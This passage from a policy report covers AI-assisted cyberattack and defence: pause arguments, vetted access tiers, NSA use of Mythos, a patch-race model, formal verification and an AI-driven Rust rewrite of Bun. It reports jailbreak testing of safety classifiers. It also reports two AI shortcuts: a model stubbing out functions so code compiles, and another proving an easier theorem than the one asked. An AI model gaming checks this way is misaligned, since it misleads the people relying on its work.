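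In the United States, the FBI responded with Countershift, a 90-day campaign that began on 30 November and involves all 55 of its field offices. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* says the campaign offers companies, police departments and county governments a defensive action for each of six changes they face, such as the need to defend "at machine speed". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an emergency bulletin about ARTEX and four similar tools on 1 December. Both agencies are trying to improve defences because removing the original program did not stop people from using it.

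The autumn attacks show that criminals can adopt a testing tool within weeks. Whether ARTEX has done more harm than good is still unclear, because police and security agencies collect reports of break-ins, but there is no comparable count of flaws that honest testers found with ARTEX and fixed. The attacks also provide little evidence of what defenders will need against stronger attackers. Closing old accounts and unused services would have stopped many of the 2026 intruders, but AISI's simulated network already had strong controls when GPT-6 Astra got into it. The model had its cyber safeguards switched off, and Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test didn't show whether it could evade a capable security team.

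### What this means for a frontier pause

Suppose the offensive-security argument is entirely right, and AI can't get better at defending without getting equally better at attacking. A frontier pause would then deprive defenders of better tools, as its opponents can argue, but it would also deprive attackers of them.

Imagine that the next model would help defenders prevent 300 break-ins a year that would otherwise happen, and help attackers carry out 200 new ones:

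net reduction in break-ins = prevented − added = 300 − 200 = 100

Suppose a model skilled at both attack and defense would prevent 100 more break-ins a year than it added. Pausing before anyone built it would then mean 100 more break-ins a year. If the model would instead prevent 200 and add 300, pausing would mean 100 fewer. The two skills could be fully entangled in both cases, so entanglement alone isn't enough to decide whether to pause.

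The entanglement of defensive and offensive skills is a much better argument against exempting defensive AI from a pause. If a model can't learn to find and judge flaws for defenders without learning to do it for attackers, exempting better defensive models of this kind also permits better attack models. Governments would have to pause both or neither. Scher and colleagues could accept that choice, because their case for a halt does not rely on better defences. The choice is harder for people who support a pause only if cyber defence keeps improving.

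To reach a verdict on security grounds, either side of the debate needs a premise about whether attackers or defenders gain more from equal progress. Chismon thinks attackers will gain more, at least in the short term. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says defenders can't use AI the way attackers can, and ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* gives Chismon's reasons. Attackers can let an agent try things and see what happens, but defenders who do so may break the systems they are supposed to protect. Defenders also have to persuade the rest of their organisation to accept the risk.

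According to Chismon, penetration testing and the search for flaws are among the tasks that defenders can already automate fairly safely, because they can test an application before it goes live and give the results to its developers. So defenders may benefit from AI soonest in the work that most resembles attack. They have more trouble automating changes to live systems, even though an attacker would have little use for a tool that makes such changes.

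Others at the NCSC are more hopeful. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* quotes the agency's claim that people in government are finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find. This is compatible with Chismon's view, because even if both sides find flaws faster, attackers can still gain more if defenders are slower to act on them.

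If attackers do gain more at first, whether a pause helps depends on what is holding defenders back. They are partly held back by ordinary work, such as finding forgotten servers, replacing old passwords and taking systems offline when nobody can patch them. Existing models are enough for this work, and often no model is needed, so a pause would give defenders time to catch up. But the NCSC also expects that AI agents will in time be the best defence against attacks like these. Chismon wants research into how to prove that an agent's action is low-risk, so that organisations can trust agents to change live systems. For example, AI might work out every network connection that a program could make. A pause wouldn't delay that analysis much if today's models can do it, but if it requires better models, a pause could prolong the attackers' advantage.

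The comparison also assumes that a pause would hold back both sides. An American pause would not have covered the DeepSeek models that most ARTEX users chose, so defenders who relied on American models might have lost improvements while many attackers kept getting them. A pause that included China would affect the two sides more evenly, but it still wouldn't have prevented the attacks of autumn 2026, because those needed only models that people already had.

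Even a correct total would not show who benefits. A bank with a large security team could use a better model to find and fix its flaws before anyone broke in. A school without a security team might never run the model on its own systems, and would encounter it only when attackers used it. Better models could therefore reduce the total number of break-ins while making the school less safe, unless someone got the defensive version to the school, or to the companies that make its software, before attackers had the same capabilities.

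## The case for separating users instead of capabilities

Since nobody knows how to train a model that finds flaws only for defenders, advocates of differential access would give better models first to defenders, such as the company that writes the school's software. They complain that AI developers usually decide whether to release a capability by asking what harm it could do, and rarely ask which defenders would suffer without it. If developers withhold a capability from everyone, intelligence services can still steal a model or train their own, and criminals can use open-weight models (whose parameters anyone may download) that are slightly behind the best. Law-abiding defenders would then have worse tools than their attackers.

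On this view, how tightly a developer should restrict a tool depends on how much damage the tool could do. Advocates describe three approaches, which developers can blend:

| Approach | Kind of tool | Who gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Low risk, such as spotting a badly configured server | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Early access and subsidies for start-ups that protect power and water companies |
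| Manage access | Medium risk, such as writing exploits | People whose identity and work the developer has checked | Security researchers who test open-source software while the developer monitors them |
| Deny by default | High risk, such as attacking as well as a state intelligence service can | A few defenders, or only the developer and governments | A government team that attacks a company's network with permission and gives it the results |

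The riskier the tool, the more skilled and secure a defender must be to get it. A rural hospital would therefore be among the last to receive a powerful model, even though ransomware gangs often attack hospitals. Advocates would address this by favouring defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers, or by having an expert team run the model for the hospital.

### One model under two names

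In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

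In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic came close to denying access by default, and chose members largely for how many others depend on them.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing's members, describing them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. When they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifiers also look for attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a rival model. They intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average,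 though Anthropic admits that some of the requests they caught were harmless. Glasswing's members got the model without its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned another version for selected biologists, with the cyber safeguards but without the biology ones.

The classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on attack tasks in Anthropic's tests, but nobody was trying to evade them. In tests where people did try, participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards that works on nearly any request) in over 1,000 hours, while the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people using them. The classifiers are separate programs from the model, so they would not hinder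 a thief who copied its parameters.

Defenders can also lose access to a tool they don't control. After the launch, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic has since restored access to both.

### Who gets access

Since 6 October Anthropic has offered its newer models at three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

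| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration; secure accounts |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Background checks, controlled devices, evidence of skill or accreditation |
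| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users | The Red Team security checks, plus an in-depth review with the US government |

Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. At every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it) and the mass destruction of data.

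The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of these tiers on Claude Opus 5.5, using 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench evaluation. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for users outside the programme and 46 for users with Defense Access. They blocked none for users with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards. On these tasks, an approved penetration tester therefore gets as much help as an attacker would get from the model without safeguards, so safety depends on approving the right people. The test doesn't measure how often the safeguards refuse legitimate defensive work, which Anthropic warns can still happen in every tier.

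OpenAI began a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. The programme started with automated identity checks for individuals, then added higher tiers with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's general model trained further for security work. It later became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products. In August OpenAI divided access into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and argued in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that trusted defenders should have frontier AI before attackers use it at scale.

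Under the current rules, OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users who are reviewing code, analysing malware or checking patches. Red users can also do advanced security assessments and use the special cyber models, but only businesses can apply for Red. To get fewer refusals, users need only Blue approval for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, Red approval for GPT-6.2 Astra, and a separate approval on top of Red for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI therefore restricts access to reduced refusals more tightly as its models improve, much as advocates of differential access recommend.

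Both companies have also found ways to serve organisations that would never pass the vetting. OpenAI lets approved security firms use its restricted models for clients without giving the clients access. Anthropic will approve a similar service if the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. A school that can afford such a firm could benefit this way.

These arrangements give AI companies influence over who succeeds in the security industry, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out. For instance, a new testing firm with no accreditation, industry membership or credited findings cannot get Red Team Access until it has been registered for a year. This rule excludes legitimate new firms as well as criminals who have just set up a company.

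### Mythos at the National Security Agency

Vetting can establish who a user is, but it doesn't ensure that the user only defends. In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, to help the agency use its Mythos model for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). It is unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up the system.

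The NSA apparently used Mythos for defence first. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency reportedly got early access through Glasswing and used the model on its own systems before testing Microsoft's. If these reports are right, the NSA was preparing to attack with a model it had received for defence about two months earlier.

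Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* gives the reported rationale for this use, which was that America's adversaries would surely use such models too. Someone who sees differential access as a way of arming their own side may have no objection. But an agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can either report it to protect everyone or leave everyone exposed by keeping it for a future operation. A developer can't determine which the agency will do by checking its identity and competence.

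### What defenders have found and fixed

In a May update on Glasswing, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of that severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. By October, Anthropic claimed at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, but that number counts flaws whether or not anyone has fixed them.

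Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, have been much slower. Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws of all kinds.

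The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the shortage of patches suspicious, criticised Anthropic for withholding details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had already answered some of these criticisms, explaining that many reports were still within the usual 90 days that maintainers get before a flaw becomes public, and that publishing details earlier would have helped attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy meant outsiders had to take much of the evidence for Glasswing on trust.

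A less powerful model may have led to more repairs. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic thinks patching went faster mainly because the companies were fixing their own code. The two counts cover different kinds of flaw, so they don't show which model is more useful. But they suggest that giving a good model to millions of people who own code might achieve more than giving an excellent one to a few hundred organisations.

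### Saxe's objection

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues for wide access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He thinks restriction mostly hurts defenders, who outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. Defenders are also already losing, so they have more reason to adopt AI quickly. A skilled team of attackers can get into almost any organisation with traditional methods, so it gains less from new ones.

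Attackers also have alternatives to closed models. Saxe estimates that open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and attackers can remove their safety training and train them further for attack. He doubts that criminals will rely on closed models whose owners watch for abuse and can cut off their access. He would therefore make the full cyber capabilities of closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to misuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, which he considers less dangerous than having democracies run their infrastructure on models under Chinese influence.

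Anthropic agrees that the capability will spread. In June it expected many other companies to have models as good as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and said hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need access to the best tools. It restricted Mythos to give important defenders time before other companies had similar models. It also said that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. One week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered good enough.

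By the time Saxe wrote, the public could use the model for most things, but a defender without special approval got answers about cybersecurity from a weaker model. His complaint has some support, since many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The new tiers reduce this problem for people who can prove who they are, since an individual researcher may now get Defense Access in two days.

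The attacks of autumn 2026 don't settle the argument. Most ARTEX users chose DeepSeek's models, as Saxe would have predicted, and the NCSC found faster attacks but no new methods. But attackers may have used cheap models partly because restrictions kept them from better ones. The NCSC also mentions "illegal API resellers", who sell access to models without permission, in a notice that Whitehouse (2026) quotes in *CTO at NCSC Summary*. The resellers' customers evidently want something they can't easily get themselves, and checking the original account holder's identity won't reveal who those customers are.

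### A race for a single flaw

The two sides disagree partly about how much a head start of a few months is worth. A simple model, made for this report with invented rates, can help illustrate the question.

Suppose that a defender and an attacker are both looking for the same flaw. Each finds it at random, the defender at a rate of *d* per month and the attacker at a rate of *a*. At a rate of 0.05, the average wait is 20 months. Once the defender finds the flaw, it takes *L* months to write a patch and install it everywhere. The defender has to find the flaw first, which has a probability of d/(a + d), and the attacker then has to go another *L* months without finding it, which has a probability of e^(−aL). So:

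chance that the attacker gets there first = 1 − [d/(a + d)] × e^(−aL)

If both rates are 0.05 per month and patching takes one month, the chance that the attacker finds the flaw before it is patched is 1 − 0.5 × 0.951, or 0.52. If AI lets both sides search ten times faster, the chance rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.607, or 0.70. Neither side searches faster than the other, but the attacker is now much more likely to find the flaw during the month of patching. If patching also became ten times faster, the chance would fall back to 0.52.

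In the next case, the defender gets the faster model four months before the attacker can start. If the defender finds the flaw in the first three months, it is safe, because it has at least a month left to patch it. The chance that it doesn't is e^(−0.5 × 3), or 0.22. The sides are then evenly matched, since the attacker still has to wait a month to start and the defender still needs a month to patch the flaw after finding it. The attacker wins half of these cases, or 0.11 of the total.

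| Monthly rate for both sides | Time to patch | Defender's head start | Chance that the attacker gets there first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 month | None | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1 month | None | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1 month | 4 months | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 3 months | None | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 4 months | 0.30 |

Saxe might object that defenders would search faster than attackers if everyone had access. Without a head start, doubling only the defender's rate, from 0.5 to 1, lowers the attacker's chance of finding the flaw before it is patched from 0.70 to 0.60. Even if the defender found the flaw instantly, the attacker would have a 0.39 chance of finding it during the month of patching. But the model fits old software better than new. A company that checks its code before release has a head start over everyone outside it, even if they have the same AI. Saxe wants defenders to use this advantage,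 among others.

Other assumptions in the model exaggerate the benefit of the head start. The model assumes the attacker finds nothing for four months, but real attackers would keep searching with older tools. If they searched at the old rate of 0.05, their chance of finding the flaw first would be 0.21 instead of 0.11. The model also assumes the system has only one flaw. If it had ten, each with an independent 0.11 chance, the attacker would find at least one of them first about 69 per cent of the time.

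A month is also optimistic for patching. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found that 45 per cent of the IT service management providers it surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Patching may get slower as defenders find more flaws, because the same few people have to fix them all. Rushing can also do damage. Wall Street executives and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed systems, according to a press report in ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026).

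The model also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from the patch. In the following week's edition of Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google's researchers describe at least one operation that no longer needs a person to turn a new patch into a working attack. If a customer installs patches late, the attacker's search may then take only hours, even if the software's maker had a long head start. This matters because, as Anthropic notes, much real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices.

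On the other hand, an attacker who finds a flaw may not use it. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck looked at 300 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Glasswing and found that attackers had exploited only two. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may not have wanted to use them. The model can't distinguish these explanations, and it would count a flaw that no criminal cares about as a loss.

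### Head starts during a frontier pause

During a frontier pause, defenders wouldn't need a new head start for each better model, but they could still lose their current lead as other developers caught up with the best existing model. To preserve that lead, a government would also have to limit those developers, as the MIRI draft's caps on training would.

Governments could also use vetting to make an exception to the pause, letting a developer train a better flaw-finding model if only approved defenders could use it. That might satisfy people who mainly fear criminals. It would do little to address the greatest fear of Scher and colleagues, that AI will take power from people, because vetting users doesn't control what the model does on its own.

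## The case for defences that attackers cannot use: proofs and memory-safe code

Vetting gives defenders a lead only until attackers get a similar model. Some people would rather use AI to build defences that keep working after that, because attackers gain little from having them too. Attackers could use these defences only to protect their own systems.

This is a case of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002). Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues develop the idea as advice for governments and funders in *Differential technology development* (2022). A protective technology may reduce the risk from a dangerous technology or replace that technology, as low-emission technologies can replace dirtier ones. In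 software, a proof that a program lacks a certain flaw would reduce a risk, while a safer programming language would replace a dangerous one. Sandbrink and colleagues find that the approach can still help late in a harmful technology's spread. This matters for software because unsafe code is already widespread, and models that find flaws in it are becoming more common.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, added a political argument to the idea. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he introduced "d/acc", which he spelled out in a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), as decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants tools that are naturally better at building and protecting than at destroying, and he doesn't want safety to depend on the right people being in charge. A proof that anyone can check would meet that second condition, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's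 access tiers would not, because a company decides who gets the best defences.

Buterin's d/acc is compatible with a pause in AI development, although he objects to slowing technology down in general. He considers that harmful, and also unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead. But he took seriously the argument that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, before anyone could build all these defences. His preferred remedy was legal liability, possibly extending to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that seemed too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could, for instance, stop working unless three international bodies signed a weekly permit.

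### Why these techniques favour defenders

A defender has to deal with every input that makes a program misbehave, because an attacker needs only one. Testing can cover every possible input only in tiny programs. A program that reads four 16-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take about 585,000 years. *Formal Verification, Casually Explained* (2018) lists the assumptions people have to make before they can call ordinary software correct, including that the tests exercise every combination of code path and variable. A proof can cover every combination at once, just as a few lines of algebra can establish a fact about all whole numbers.

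Defenders also control the code, since only the people who operate a server can replace its software. An attacker who obtains a safer version of OpenSSL can do little with it except run a safer server. Criminals can also secure their own programs, and some ransomware gangs have written theirs in Rust, but this gives them no new way into other people's programs.

### Proving that a length check works

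Formal verification starts with a precise statement of what a program should do. Take a function that answers messages like the ones in Heartbleed. Let *r* be the number of bytes that arrived and *s* the number that the message is supposed to contain. Programmers number the bytes from 0, so the last one is at position *r* − 1. A correct function could work like this:

1. If s > r, discard the message.
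2. Otherwise, copy the bytes at positions 0, 1, …, s − 1 into the reply.

**The specification** has two conditions, which must hold for every possible *s*, *r* and message:

- A: every position *i* that the function reads satisfies 0 ≤ i < r.
- B: if s ≤ r, the reply consists of the first *s* bytes of the message.

Condition A rules out the leak. Condition B is there because a function that ignored every message would satisfy A perfectly and be useless.

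The proof has two cases. If *s* > *r*, the function discards the message and reads nothing, so neither condition can fail. If *s* ≤ *r*, the function reads only positions *i* < *s*, so *i* < *r*, which proves A. B follows by induction. After zero copies, the first zero bytes of the reply are right. If the first *k* bytes are right after *k* copies, copying the byte at position *k* makes the first *k* + 1 right. The reply is therefore right after *s* copies.

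**The machine check** takes the place of a careful reader. Someone writes the conditions and the proof in a language such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. It applies the same rules whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof. *Vitalik* (Buterin, 2026), an essay on proving software correct, shows how Lean users can let an automatic procedure handle routine arithmetic, such as getting from i < s ≤ r to i < r.

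A failed proof can reveal the flaw. If a programmer leaves out step 1, as OpenSSL's did, the proof of A has to derive i < r from i < s without knowing that s ≤ r, which is impossible. For example, if one byte arrives and the message claims two, the function reads position 1, which lies outside the message. The proof fails because the code never compares s with r, so a maintainer would know to add that comparison.

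Researchers have verified much larger programs than this. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program should. A flaw in either could undermine everything that relies on it, so both were good candidates for such a large effort. seL4 had fewer than ten thousand lines of C when its team completed the first proof in 2009, but the proof was many times longer and took specialists years. Even a short proof can take people a long time to formalise. In *Why Lean* (2026), a programmer describes spending two or three painful weeks getting a one-page proof from a mathematics paper into Lean.

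### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the properties people state and the code they verify. Buterin lists several failures of verified software and attributes them to these two limits.

CompCert shows how an assumption can be wrong. Researchers found in 2011 that it could produce an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. Its formal description of the chip set no limit on the number because its developers expected the next program in the chain to catch oversized ones. Random tests of a later variant of CompCert revealed that the instruction "nand" came out as "and", which reverses its result.

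In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified systems that run across several computers. They found serious bugs where verified code depended on unverified code, tools or assumptions about the outside world. Some of these bugs could crash servers or return wrong answers. The proofs worked for the core algorithms but did not protect users from bugs in the rest of the system.

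The problem was still occurring in November 2025, when Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, a cryptographic library with verified parts, produced different keys and signatures on different computers from the same input. The error was in code for certain ARM chips, and nobody had finished the proof for that code. In another library from the same project, a malformed message could crash the program.

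Conditions A and B have gaps too. Neither limits how long the function may take, so a version that took an hour to answer each message would satisfy both. Buterin notes that Ethereum's developers recognised the importance of resisting denial-of-service attacks only after painful experience, although that property is easy to state formally. Some attacks bypass the software's inputs. An attacker a few metres away may be able to recover a key by recording small changes in a device's electrical signals while it encrypts data. A proof can rule this out only if it includes a realistic description of what such an attacker can measure.

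The best candidates for verification are programs with a simple purpose and a complicated implementation. Encryption is a good example, because describing what it should achieve takes far fewer words than writing the code. One team has proved that anyone who could break the secrecy of Signal's key exchange just by listening in could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who interfere with the messages. A hospital's booking system is a much worse candidate, because a full description of what the staff want from it might be as long as the program and just as likely to contain mistakes.

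Buterin therefore wants to verify a small core and keep the rest of a system in sandboxes, which limit what each part can touch. Karger and Schell recommended a security kernel for similar reasons in 1974, and Ranum liked compartments. In a post reproduced in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, Buterin expects a difficult transition, followed by a world that favours defenders more than today's does. He rejects the common claim that AI's skill at finding bugs will make secure code impossible. If he is right, an intruder who gets into a photo viewer in 2035 may find nothing worth stealing, though a flaw in the core would expose everything it protects.

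### AI that writes proofs

Until recently, formal verification was rare because it took so much work. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) called it "a bit of a fringe pursuit" and expected AI to bring it into ordinary software engineering. Writing proofs suits AI models unusually well because a mechanical checker can reject their mistakes. Buterin suggests letting a model work on a proof unsupervised for hours and then checking only the statement it has proved.

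Some programmers already work this way. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, published in April 2026, Yoichi Hirai describes AI agents that add and reorganise Lean proofs while he approves their changes on his phone in a café. He reports 200 to 600 changes per day, but a project could make that many without proving anything useful. Hirai himself writes that passing the automatic checks "usually means correct".

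Buterin's colleagues in the Ethereum community are building a version of Ethereum's virtual machine, the program that runs its contracts, directly in low-level instructions. This version could be very fast, but such code is hard for people to read, so the developers want to prove that it always behaves the same way as a slower version written for human readers. Buterin points out that the two could still share a fatal flaw, because a proof that they match doesn't show that either is right. He recommends expressing the same intention in several different ways and checking that they agree.

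According to a paper on a tool called Lean Atlas, cited in *Why Lean*, 95 to 99 per cent of a project's proofs need no human review if people trust the checker and Lean's standard mathematical library. For the rest, a person has to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted, which is harder than skimming routine steps. Buterin once found that Leanstral, a model specialised in writing Lean, had replaced the statement he asked it to prove with an easier one. The checker would have accepted a valid proof of that easier statement.

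### Languages that rule out memory errors

Memory-safe languages give a weaker guarantee than a full proof, but programmers get it without writing a specification for each program. In C, a program can read the byte at position 100 of a 20-byte message and get whatever is stored there. Rust stores the length of a block of data with its address and, when necessary, checks the requested position against that length. If the position is too large, the program stops.

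Rust also prevents errors in which a program keeps using memory after freeing it. Each piece of data has one owner, such as a variable, and Rust frees the data's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, but the compiler rejects code that could use it after that memory is freed, or that would free the same memory twice. Attackers have long exploited both kinds of mistake in C programs.

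These rules apply to ordinary Rust, but programmers can mark a passage "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't check, such as calling a library written in C. Stopping a program may also help an attacker who wants to keep a hospital's server down and can send enough bad messages to do it. A memory-safe server can still leak data. If it reused one large block of memory for every message, it could echo part of the previous message, because those bytes would lie within the block. Condition A would forbid this, since it limits the function to the bytes that arrived in the current message.

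Google is moving Android to memory-safe languages gradually, by writing more of its new code in them and leaving much of the old code in place. It has reported a large fall in the share of Android's vulnerabilities that come from memory errors. This is partly because old code tends to get safer as people find and fix its flaws, so preventing new ones brings much of the benefit without a complete rewrite. But the gradual approach won't reach the large amount of C that people still run and nobody is actively improving. DARPA's TRACTOR programme is more ambitious, and aims to translate C automatically into Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write.

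### Rewriting Bun

One recent translation started from Zig, which, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account of what the model can do is not independent.

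Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. He had it work out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one copy of the model wrote the code and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. Up to 64 copies ran at once. When the translated parts were first combined, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

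The model sometimes took shortcuts. When told to make the code compile, it replaced some troublesome functions with empty ones. Sumner responded by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He merged the new version once it passed Bun's entire test suite of over a million checks on all six platforms.

The job cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Human rewrites also tend to overrun, and according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years. But the price leaves out Sumner's own time, the work that followed the merge, and the years people had spent writing the tests, without which he would have had little idea whether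 the translation worked.

By July, he knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig version performed a necessary step inside a check. Rust removes that type of check from finished programs, so it removed the step too. Memory safety does not prevent this kind of mistake.

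Another fault shows the benefit more clearly. The translation accidentally lowered the number of file names that Bun could store, so the program reached an old counting error from the Zig code. The Rust version stopped instead of writing past the end of a list. Zig would also have stopped with its safety checks on, but Bun's developers had turned them off on Mac and Linux to gain speed. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. They range from crashes to help text in the wrong colour, and he doesn't count how many were security flaws.

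Critics pointed to the amount of new code marked unsafe. *Slopcoding at 90k GitHub stars*, a blog post from the day after the merge, counted over 13,000 unsafe blocks across 56 per cent of the files. Deno, a comparable Rust program written by people, had about 3,000 across 27 per cent. Per line of code, Bun had roughly twice as many. Sumner replies that about 4 per cent of the code is unsafe, that most of these passages are single lines dealing with C or C++ libraries, and that he expects the number to fall as his team tidies up. Even so, the reviewers had found places where code that compiled would have let a C library use memory after Rust had freed it.

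After the merge, the team completed 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool and tested Bun's parsers around the clock with generated input, which led to about 15 further fixes. The programmer Simon Willison noted in July that the Rust version had not yet had a numbered release outside Bun's test channel. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had been using the Rust version since June, and Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed. The lack of complaints is encouraging evidence of reliability, but attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never send.

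### One-sided techniques, two-sided models

Translating Bun gave attackers nothing they could use against other programs, but the same can't be said of Fable 5, the model that translated it, because it is Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Sumner also relied on finding flaws, the skill that defenders and attackers share. At least two of the three copies of the model working on each piece of code only looked for flaws, and without them he might have merged many more mistakes.

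Trying to write a proof can also help attackers. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, asked AI models to examine part of its C++ code. *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that frontier models often missed bugs during ordinary review but found them when they tried to write proofs in Rocq. This is a good reason to use verification, as the company argues, but an attacker could look for bugs in an open-source program the same way, without intending to finish the proof.

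| Result of trying to prove a property | What a defender gets | What an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| The proof succeeds | Assurance about that property | Advice to look elsewhere |
| It fails because the code is wrong | A flaw to fix | A flaw that may be worth exploiting |
| It fails for another reason | A better specification, or wasted time | A false lead |

The case in the last row is common enough to matter. A proof about the length field might fail because the function assumes that another part of the program has already checked the length, or because the person or model attempting the proof wasn't skilled enough. An attacker would have to find out whether a bad message could reach the function and do harm, whereas a defender could add the missing check just in case.

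Developers who verify a program before releasing it have an advantage, because they find every flaw in the middle row before outsiders have a copy. When a defender finds a flaw this way in software already in use, the patch has to be installed before attackers exploit the flaw. Translating code into a memory-safe language brings a similar problem. Bun's list of fixed bugs helps people decide whether to upgrade, but it also tells attackers what to look for in copies that haven't been upgraded.

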